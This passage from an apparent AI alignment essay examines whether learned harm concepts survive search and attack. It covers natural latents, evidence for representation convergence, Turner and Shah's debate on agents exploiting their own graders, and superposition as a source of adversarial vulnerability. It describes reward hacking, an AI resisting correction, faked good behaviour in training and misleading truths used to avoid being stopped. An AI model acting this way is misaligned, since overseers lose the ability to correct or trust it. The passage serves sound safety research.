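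The redundancy condition, that each leaf determines Alice's latent, guarantees a translation because Bob's latent has to account for everything the two leaves have in common. Since both leaves reveal the species, his latent must contain it. The condition is also necessary. Bob could use either leaf as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each leaf determines her latent. If she tracks the species and the holes in the north leaf, while Bob tracks only the species, he can't reconstruct the holes.

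Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. If Bob's latent misses mediation by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is whether the first batch came up mostly heads, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

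### Rare inputs

The bound of 0.12 bits is only an average over the distribution that Alice and Bob share. For a yes-or-no concept, Bob could meet the bound while having no idea of the answer in 12% of cases, and so getting it wrong in 6%. A harm concept that disagreed with the human one on a random 1 plan in 10,000 would add only about 0.0015 bits. Two learners could therefore agree far more closely than the coin example requires and still disagree about the plan that a planner comparing 10,000 options would choose.

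Exact agreement doesn't remove the problem, because it covers only inputs that have some probability of occurring. Suppose that in the wood every oak leaf has both a distinctive outline and a distinctive texture. Alice identifies the species from the outline and Bob from the texture. Their latents agree on every leaf that falls, so the theorem holds with no error. If someone then makes an artificial leaf with an oak's outline and a birch's texture, Alice classifies it as oak and Bob as birch. The theorem allows this because such a leaf had zero probability in the distribution on which they agreed.

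The same gap appears in ordinary machine learning. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that the data determine the best possible predictor only for inputs that have positive probability. Some adversarial attacks use inputs outside that set, where the network has to extrapolate.

### How a network stores the concept

In 2023, three researchers wrote out formal proofs of Wentworth's earlier theorems, along with a detailed critique. They objected, among other things, that the theory covers what information a system has but ignores how the system stores it. Their example was a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but nobody can recover it. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's,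 but not that anyone can find the function or that the later layers of a network can compute it.

The obstacle can be much simpler than cryptography. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and a plan is harmful exactly when the signs match. The pair determines whether the plan is harmful, but a linear readout can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Even when a single direction separates harmful plans from harmless ones, the two groups may lie 0.01 apart along it or 100 apart. The information is the same in both cases, but a push of 0.01 is enough to make the first readout misclassify a plan. A readout's robustness depends on this distance, which information theory does not measure.

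The critics also objected that the result depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Their positions share information, since each reveals which side the other is on. If physicists instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the shared information can disappear. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. The critics doubted that this was enough, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable too. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob have already agreed on $X_1$ and $X_2$.

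The version with two observations does address another of the critics' complaints, that the older theorems held only at infinite distance. A theory of useful concepts has to work at finite distances, because a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The critics' doubts about evidence are harder to answer. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but after more than three years of theoretical work he had published no major experimental test. He accepted several of the criticisms, including those about encoding and infinite limits.

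A natural latent may not exist. For two observations, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone (redundancy) and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. Many physical harms plausibly come close to meeting these conditions, because an injury leaves traces in a patient's body, a doctor's notes and a family's behaviour. Deception is a less promising candidate because a successful liar hides the lie from the victim. The victim's evidence then doesn't determine whether deception took place, so redundancy fails in the cases that matter most.

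### Whether trained networks converge

The best-known evidence that networks find the same concepts comes from work by Huh and colleagues in 2024. They proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that concepts converge in practice.

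Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model's activations. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in two models, the score for $n$ items is the average share that they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

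Better language models had higher scores when paired with vision models, but the scores were modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one typical pair, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Koepke and colleagues then enlarged the pool to 15 million items, and the score fell to 0.008. A photograph of a car has few close neighbours in a small pool, so both models have to pick the same ones. With more items to choose from, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. The score for pictures and text also held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the pool instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that the two kinds of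 model agree on broad categories but organise the details within a category differently. They also tested 55 language models. Among recent ones, the link between capability and overlap levelled off when they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, but it partly continued on benchmarks closer to predicting text.

Large networks can also look alike by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some standard similarity scores rise with the width of the networks even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best match found. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and rescaled the real scores accordingly. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between language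 ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once, because one is local and ignores distances while the other is global and uses them. They built a global measure that ignores distances by connecting all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counting the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability after the correction. Next they gave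 each shared link a weight that depends on its normalised lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ in the two models:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

The number $\tau$ sets how much disagreement is tolerable. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps about 91% of its weight when $\tau=1$, but less than 0.01% when $\tau=0.01$. As You and colleagues lowered $\tau$, the agreement weakened and its growth with capability flattened.

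The most recent analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on parts of all these re-examinations. About 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. The correction for chance can also overcorrect when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but with fixed layers the trend across language models stayed positive. Shi and colleagues therefore regard global convergence as an open question. They attribute the collapse in large pools at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items lie much closer together than the ten nearest among 1,024.

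Models can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so the resemblance may come largely from their shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related concern that some of the measured alignment reflects spurious correlations. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

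On balance, there is a good case for agreement on broad categories but a weak one for agreement on fine detail, at least between pictures and text. Agreement on broad categories is roughly what Wentworth's claim about the inputs to values requires. But an attack on an image classifier typically changes a picture by far less than the difference between two photographs of the same kind of object, so broad agreement on natural pictures gives little protection against it. Adversarial examples also count against the strong form of the hypothesis. Freiesleben takes them as evidence that networks learn human concepts alongside others that people don't use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. These extra concepts can be reliable predictors on ordinary images, and he speculates that for pure prediction they outnumber the human ones.

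### What convergence would protect against

The hypothesis helps most against ontological brittleness. The theorem identifies concepts for which there must be a translation of the kind de Blanc wanted, from the new world model back to the old one. His example, temperature, is also the standard example of a natural latent. If the old physics predicted two parts of a gas correctly, and the new physics has variables that explain everything the two parts have in common, then the old temperature is a function of the new variables.

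The theorem protects a concept under a new theory only if that theory makes the same predictions as the old one, as the hospital assistant's concept of death shows. In the old records, the state of a patient's heart and the state of the brain each determined whether the patient was dead. If their finer details were otherwise unrelated, "dead" was a natural latent, and it would survive any new theory of biology that made the same predictions about hearts and brains. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains were dead, an outcome to which the old model had given almost no probability. A model that accounts for these patients makes different predictions, so the theorem no longer applies.

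The benefit is partial for unfamiliar inputs. A learner that can identify a tree from either of two leaves can still do so when one is missing or damaged. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems that must tolerate unreliable inputs to favour natural latents. But an unfamiliar situation can affect every part of the input at once. For example, the odd camera angles that make image classifiers fail change the whole image.

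Redundancy could also hinder an attacker who controls only part of the input. If the attacker replaces the north leaf, it no longer matches the south leaf, and a readout that compares the two could detect the mismatch. But a network may not make that comparison, and a user who writes the whole prompt or a planner that shapes the whole outcome can alter both leaves together.

Convergence could even make search more dangerous. Suppose developers have a second model check every plan the first approves, and each model wrongly approves 1 plan in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve only about 1 plan in 100 million. If they have converged on the same concept with the same flaws, the figure stays at 1 in 10,000, and an attack that works on one model is likely to work on the other.

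## Whether an agent searches for the flaws in its own values

Of the searchers that could find a flaw in a concept, the agent's own planner matters most for the inheritance argument, because it takes part in every decision and improves as the agent does. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that only agents built in a particular and avoidable way use their planners to search for flaws in their own values. If he is right, an agent could have a brittle concept of harm and still avoid harm reliably, because it would have no reason to look for cases where the concept fails.

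### Two children

Turner objects to a common design in which one component proposes plans, another, the grader, scores them, and the proposer wants only a high score. He illustrates the problem with a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about choosing plans that she would judge to be hard-working and well-behaved.

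At first the boy would act the same way whether he cared about hard work or about his mother's judgement. But if he cares about her judgement, he will study it as he gets smarter. He may notice that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that put him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time at the gym. If he became superintelligent, he would look for whatever breaks her judgement completely. Turner imagines a sequence of strange symbols on a blackboard that makes the boy's model of his mother give a mark of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who simply cares about hard work has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

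Turner also describes how the boy who cares about hard work might make a decision. Before class he meets some friends, who start talking about a video game. He predicts that the game will be on his mind during maths and that he will learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He never looks for the plan he would rate most highly. Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A love of sweets might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for a sweet when one is in view, and a person could lose many of these rules and still love sweets. Turner argues that such a value provides no single number for a planner to maximise. The value directs the search for plans, and the agent has no reason to search for flaws in it.

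On this view, robustness matters far more for a grader than for a value. Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white. He expects both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, although at most one has exactly the right goal. An AI that cared only about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan produces would stop making diamonds once it found an easier way to raise the estimate. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will fail even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner.

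Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, pointed out an ambiguity in this argument. Almost any agent has something that comes up with plans and something that grades them. In people, the grade is roughly the feeling that an idea is good. A hedonist also includes that feeling in his picture of the world and makes plans to produce it. Turner agreed that grading is harmless in itself, and clarified that he meant agents that optimise mainly or only for the grade.

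However, a planner can exploit its grader without thinking about it. A program that attacks an image classifier, for example, has no concept of the classifier and simply keeps whichever change raises the score. Turner therefore also rejects designs in which an agent scores every possible plan by its own concept of diamonds and takes the best. Although such an agent wants diamonds, searching through so many plans puts it at risk of choosing one that exploits flaws in its concept.

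### How selected error grows with search

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect behind this danger the optimizer's curse. When someone scores several options imperfectly and picks the top one, an error has probably raised its score, so it tends to be worse than the score suggests.

Suppose a plan has true value $V$ and the agent gives it the score $S = V + E$, where $E$ is an error unrelated to $V$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$, the average true value of plans with score $s$ is

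$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\;s$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, half of every score is error on average. With both set to 1, the plan that an agent chooses looks like this:

| Plans compared | Average score of the best | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

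The overestimate grows from 0.6 to 4.3, but the true value grows just as much. An agent with errors of this kind should keep searching if the search takes few resources. The results will keep improving, even as they fall further short of the agent's estimates. Turner gives the example of someone who compares three research directions and is grumpy while considering one of them. That person may choose badly, but the mistake is unlikely to be a disaster.

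Errors with heavy tails are much more dangerous. A standard normal error exceeds 6 about once in a billion cases. A Cauchy error, whose distribution looks similar near the middle but falls off far more slowly, exceeds 6 about once in 19 cases. If value is still normal but the errors are Cauchy, plans that score 3 are worth about 0.7 on average, plans that score 10 about 0.2, and plans that score 100 about 0.02. The best of a million plans typically scores in the hundreds of thousands but is worth no more than a plan picked at random, because almost any very high score comes from a very large error.

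Thomas Kwa and colleagues called this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable when people aim at it. They analysed language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They proved that if the errors in the reward have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while drifting very little and being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. They also searched for the highest scores that several open reward models would give, and the errors looked light-tailed. That is somewhat reassuring, but they warned that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

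The arithmetic so far also assumes that errors are unrelated to a plan's value. If the agent tends to overrate harmful plans, as it may with plans that skip safety checks, the plan it picks can be much worse than a random one. So whether choosing among plans makes an agent's values fail depends on how widely it searches and how bad its worst errors are.

### Why a reflective agent might avoid the search

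As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed discounting each score according to its reliability. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan scores 3, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an exotic plan scores 10, with an error standard deviation of 3. By the formula above, the familiar plan is worth 2.4 on average and the exotic one only 1, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. But if it wrongly believes that it judges exotic plans just as accurately, it will value the exotic plan at 8 and choose it. Turner accepts that a search over enough plans would find cases where the agent misjudges its own reliability.

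He answers that a sensible agent would not run such a search. An agent that can think about its own thinking can predict that spending the next hour looking for whatever plan impressed it most would be a poor way to get diamonds, and that studying geology would be better. It can predict this without knowing where its flaws are.

Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, suggested a way to make this precise. Suppose the agent's evaluator $\hat U$ imperfectly estimates an ideal utility function $U$, and the agent uses it to rate the plan "search as widely as possible and carry out whatever maximises $\hat U$". The evaluation can take into account that some plans would score very highly on $\hat U$ and badly on $U$, and that this search would find them. The plan therefore gets a low score, and the agent doesn't carry it out. Turner doubted that people have any ideal utility function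 behind their many separate values, but thought his own account allowed the same reasoning.

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* uses a similar argument to explain why an AI that cared about human flourishing would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not make themselves believe that "the moon" is a white paper circle taped to the ceiling, because by their present values, that would do nothing to save the moon. A remark on the passage notes that people fail at this all the time. The paper also raises the question of how developers would know that the activations they had chosen represented human flourishing rather than a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. Reflection would not correct that mistake, because an AI that valued such videos would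 protect this value just as carefully.

Turner also admits that an agent can run into its own flaws without searching for them. A commenter suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that a brain operation would make him less distractible, and ask a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that the boy isn't looking for such mistakes, so they should be far rarer than under a deliberate search.

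One of an agent's values can also drive the search for flaws in another. Turner's example is a person who wants a golden laptop and persuades themselves that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help others. Their desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to their altruism. Turner expects an intelligent enough agent to settle such conflicts by something like negotiation among its values. Until it does, this is a serious gap in the case for values that steer, because harm avoidance usually limits plans that an agent makes for other reasons. A planner trying to finish a project quickly has an incentive to find harmful shortcuts that its concept of harmlessness permits, even if nothing in the agent maximises that concept.

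### Strong selection under any design

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the most sustained reply. He argues that if an AI is to do useful things that people could not have planned themselves, some process has to select its plans strongly for good outcomes. If that process is slightly off target, the outcomes will be bad, wherever in the system it operates. The problem appears as a fooled grader if the agent aims at a grader's score, and as values slightly different from the intended ones if the agent has values of its own. Turner assumes that the mother in his story succeeds in giving her son a love of hard work. Shah asks why she wouldn't instead produce a boy who loves challenges, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

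Shah adds that considering only two or three plans is no protection in itself, because those plans are unlikely to be random. A plan generator might have learned over a million training episodes to propose whatever its evaluator rates highly. Most of the selection would then have happened before the agent compared its last three ideas, so the number of plans it consciously compares can greatly understate how hard the whole system has searched.

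Turner replied that this confuses two very different requirements. A grader that an agent maximises has to be right about every plan the agent could think of, whereas a value can be imperfect in many ways without much effect. He wrote that if an odd impulse took over his decisions only when he saw a particular QR code, his life would probably turn out much the same.

Shah agreed that losing one small rule would not destroy a value, but he worried about training that rewards the wrong thing. Developers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds, or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds at the time. The agent could then come to value pictures, or fill the universe with clear quartz. Such a value would steer the agent's planning just as Turner describes, and the agent would use all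 of its intelligence to pursue it.

Byrnes argued that if the programmer's concept of a diamond differs from the AI's, the programmer will see the AI as exploiting a loophole when the AI thinks it has found a wonderful new way to make diamonds. The conflict seems to disappear in Turner's account only because the account leaves out the programmer.

Two commenters debated this question using an invented substance, the "liemond", which the agent's value concept counts as a diamond and which is much easier to make in large quantities. One commenter expected any intelligent planner to discover liemonds, since planners look for ways to get more of what the value function rates highly. The other answered that the agent would learn how to get diamonds by reading about them, visiting jewellers and studying how people synthesise them, and that almost everything it found would concern real diamonds.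 Each real diamond would then sharpen its concept further.

The first commenter replied that a person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a future computer can run their minds in a pleasant simulation. Evolution gave people this concern, and by its standard the idea is a bizarre exploit, because the simulated people have no genes. But the person is applying the value in a new situation and doesn't feel that they are cheating.

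The strongest objection to relying on reflection is that an agent can recognise only some of its errors as errors. Suppose a planning assistant's harm readout gives a low score to a plan that its world model predicts will poison a town's water. If the assistant also understands that its readout is fallible and should detect poisoning, reflection can expose the error. If training instead gave it a concept of harm that covers injuries but leaves out slow poisoning, its world model and its values may agree completely. Careful reflection would then find nothing wrong, and the assistant may even resist correction. Turner's argument therefore gives some reason to expect protection against a misfiring readout, but very little reason to expect it when the concept of harm itself is incomplete.

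Another commenter defended Turner's preferred design on the grounds that it requires less. An agent that maximises a grader's score needs both the right motive and a grader it can't exploit, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right motive. Shah thought that both requirements came from the difficulty of evaluating an AI's plans accurately. Developers who can't tell good plans from bad ones will reward the wrong thoughts in training, so they will also fail to instil the right motive. The commenter preferred to describe the shared difficulty as understanding the reasons behind a model's decisions. By then the two were close to agreement. The commenter still found Turner's design more promising on balance but no longer claimed that this was obvious.

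### Learned faces

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggested in 2022 that machines might learn human values closely enough, as they had learned human faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a human face, and a small mistake, such as leaving out the nose, would ruin it. Image generators had still learned from examples to produce faces that most people could not tell from photographs.

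The usual reply is that a generator of this kind produces typical faces, whereas a planner that maximises its values searches for the most extreme case. The image that scores highest on a face detector need not look like a face. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that a classifier would label as cats with high confidence, some of the results looked like static. Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence that networks can learn intricate concepts, but much weaker evidence that those concepts stay accurate under a search for the highest score.

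Much depends on which of the two a real planner resembles. One commenter on liemonds thought a planner would be more like a generator. If someone drew 10,000 images from a good face generator and kept the five that a face detector scored highest, the commenter would bet that all five were faces. The other commenter agreed for a search of that size. Picking one image in 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, and the result is safe if it takes more than that to make the generator produce a fake. But training the generator itself to raise the detector's score would probably teach it to produce fakes.

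A simple formula connects the two cases. Let $P_0(h)$ be the probability that a generator trained on past experience proposes plan $h$, let $U(h)$ be the agent's score for it, and suppose the agent chooses each plan with probability

$$P(h) \propto P_0(h)\,e^{U(h)/T}$$

The smaller $T$ is, the more the agent favours high scores over the plans that experience suggests. Suppose ordinary plans all score about 10, but one proposal in a billion fools the evaluator and scores 40. The agent chooses the deceptive plan about 0.002% of the time with $T=3$, about 0.3% with $T=2$, and 99.99% with $T=1$. The concept and the generator are the same in each case, but a threefold change in $T$ turns a negligible risk into near certainty. Both sides of the faces dispute can therefore be right about different planners.

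### Helpers and main systems

Turner criticised agents that want high marks from a grader. He did not object to using graders in training, where a reward changes the agent without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. But training also involves a search, which can favour behaviour that fools the grader even if the agent never thinks about it.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a main system from the helper system used to train it. It treats flaws in the helper as the greater worry, because they can affect what the main system comes to value. Its subjective ratings separate the main system's ability to exploit the helper from its incentive to do so, and Turner's argument is almost entirely about incentive. In imitation learning, the main system has some ability but little incentive, because it isn't rewarded for fooling anyone. A scheme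 that repeatedly trains a system to imitate an amplified version of itself is rated high for ability but low for incentive, for a medium overall risk. For tools that audit a finished system, ability is rated low and incentive medium.

If the main system has good values but an adversary could exploit it, FAR AI sees less cause for alarm. Such a system might recognise the weakness and repair itself, much as Turner's reflective agent would avoid plans that might fool it. But even a superintelligent system might never become robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes the result as a volatile situation that could collapse into chaos, with systems frequently exploiting each other. Turner's defence offers little protection against this, because an agent that never searches for its own flaws can still meet another agent that does. He accepts that the hard-working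 boy would probably be fooled if someone who wanted to minimise hard work controlled what the boy saw and heard.

### Concepts that are only roughly human

Even without a hostile search, an AI's concepts may not match human ones exactly. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect current training methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but most of those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers shape their behaviour, so their motives can at least refer to human-like concepts.

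In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith asks whether safety requires an AI's concepts to closely match human ones. A non-human concept of honesty could be reliable enough if it leads the AI to behave safely in the situations it will face. Developers would then have to ensure that the AI's motives extend safely to the unfamiliar inputs that matter in practice, which is a much weaker requirement than staying safe under a search over every possible input. The AI would need distributional robustness, as defined earlier, instead of adversarial robustness.

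The argument works best when the AI's safety comes from refusing to do certain things rather than from maximising some measure of goodness. Suppose an assistant's concept of lying covers false statements but not true statements meant to mislead. It may seldom mislead anyone if it only wants to answer ordinary questions, but if it also has a long-term project that people might stop, it has a reason to look for misleading truths that it doesn't count as lies. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. When a rule blocks one way of reaching a goal, the agent takes the closest one that the rule still allows.

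He also grants that the argument gives no extra protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour in training, and that less human-like motives make the remaining problems harder. Developers need the AI to behave safely the first time it could do serious damage, and such motives make it harder to predict whether it will. So a roughly human concept may be good enough for a system with modest goals, but it becomes less reliable as the system gains other goals that conflict with it.

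### Design facts that would decide the dispute

Turner published a rough sketch, in code, of his preferred design, but left much of it unspecified. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five modifications at a time and accepts one if it increases the number of diamonds the agent expects. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah said this looked exactly like a program for raising a grader's score. Turner answered that a true grader-optimiser would be trying to raise its own evaluation of diamonds, and would have learned from experience to propose different modifications.

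Shah has a point about the loop, because attacks on image classifiers also proceed by small steps and succeed after far fewer trials than a random search would need. A planner that takes small steps can therefore make a lot of progress towards a flaw. Whether this planner would do so depends on where its five modifications come from. If they resemble plans that have worked before, the planner may stay among cases that its concept handles well. But if it learned to propose whatever raises the score, it is good at finding flaws.

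It also matters which part of the agent learns from a mistake. In one commenter's scenario, an agent under training finds a bug in its value function about every 100 steps and exploits it to get an undeserved high score. People mark the outcome as bad, and training corrects the value function after about 50 steps. The correction doesn't reach the planner, which proposed the trick, so the agent keeps its habit of trying tricks and gets another high score when it finds the next bug. Developers could correct the planner too, but the commenter feared that this would discourage useful exploration. Another commenter expected the habit to fade anyway, because ordinary ways of making diamonds earn reward much more consistently.

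The problem also gets worse as the number of possible plans grows. Turner thinks it is fairly mild for an agent that seeks approval for one action at a time from a short list. With 20 possible actions, a grader has to evaluate only 20 options correctly at each step, but if it grades plans of ten actions, there are about ten trillion. If a single action can be three paragraphs of text, the number of options is enormous even for one step, and he expects a clever agent to find text that fools the grader.

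Some tasks may require wide search. A commenter on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* argued that an agent has to optimise against a learned reward when it can't copy existing behaviour and can't learn enough by practising. It then has no true reward to learn from, only its own model of the world and estimate of what is good. The commenter doubted that this necessarily makes the agent hard to align. Still, nobody has done these tasks before, so past experience offers the least guidance about which plans to trust.

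Developers could test much of this in settings where they can measure true value independently. They could let a planner consider ten plans, then a thousand, then a million, and compare the chosen plan's score with its true value each time. If true value keeps rising with the score, the errors are mild or the planner is avoiding them. If true value falls while the score rises, the planner is finding flaws, whatever its designers intended. Repeating the test with an agent that controls its own search would show whether it stops searching before true value starts to fall, as Turner predicts. The test would still miss any flaw that the agent's values share with the developers' measure of true value.

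## Why concept directions can be attacked: experiments on superposition

Turner and Shah disagreed about whether an agent would search for flaws in its own concepts, but neither doubted that learned concepts have flaws. One explanation for these flaws is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network tracks, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". In superposition, the features' directions have to overlap, so content unrelated to harm can raise or lower the harm readout.

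### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

In a layer with $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. But when features have overlapping directions, each active feature makes others look slightly active too. A network can tolerate this interference when its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

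*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the simplest case, in which two features share a single number. Suppose a network adds 1 to the number when a text is in French and subtracts 1 when it mentions a dog. A later layer can read a positive number as French and a negative one as a dog. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the other, only 1 text in 10,000 has both. In those texts the number is zero, and the network detects neither feature. If the network used the number only for French, it would miss the dog in 1 text in 100, so sharing causes far fewer misses on ordinary texts. But someone can hide a mention of a dog from the network by writing the text in French.

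Networks learn such arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

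As given earlier, the readout of feature $j$ is $a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from every other active feature, each weighted by its overlap with $j$.

Suppose sixty features unrelated to harm each overlap the harm direction by 0.05. An ordinary request might fully activate three of them, which adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to the harm readout. A network can learn a threshold, such as 0.2, that removes small amounts like this. But an adversary who nudges all sixty features up by 0.3 adds 60 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.9, nearly as much as a full activation of the harm concept. If the overlaps were −0.05 instead, the same nudges would subtract 0.9 and cancel most of the readout from a real harm. In practice, some overlaps are positive and some are negative, so their effects partly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can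 choose the direction of each nudge so that they all push the readout the same way.

Changing the harm feature makes the request more or less harmful, so the readout should move. Changing the other sixty features leaves the true answer the same, so if the readout moves, the result is an adversarial example. These changes have a smaller effect on the readout. If the adversary's total change has Euclidean length at most $B$, the best change to the other sixty features moves the readout by $0.05\sqrt{60}\,B\approx0.39B$, while changing the harm feature moves it by $B$.

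Denser packing makes this indirect route more powerful. For $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, a classical bound cited by Shi and colleagues implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least $d/m-1$ on average. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound is 4. The indirect route then typically moves a readout by about $2B$ or more, at least twice as far as changing the feature itself does.

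### Experiments that vary superposition

Elhage and colleagues measured how much damage an attack could do to their small networks if it changed the input by at most 10% of the average input's length. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data might not help, because superposition can remain the best solution for ordinary inputs no matter how many the network sees. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability to attack is due to superposition.

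Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The training data varied in sparsity, from inputs containing every feature to inputs containing each feature 10% of the time. Sparser data led the networks to store more features per dimension, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. The correlation was about 0.99 for the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had designed. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, plausibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so the network's threshold can remove it.

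Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore retrained the networks at the same sparsity levels on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared closely, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network as in the other. Yet the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

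They then turned to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features of such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust classifiers were easier to rebuild, as expected if they contained less superposition. Images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the classifier's last stage as clean images did, but a weaker attack hardly changed the number there.

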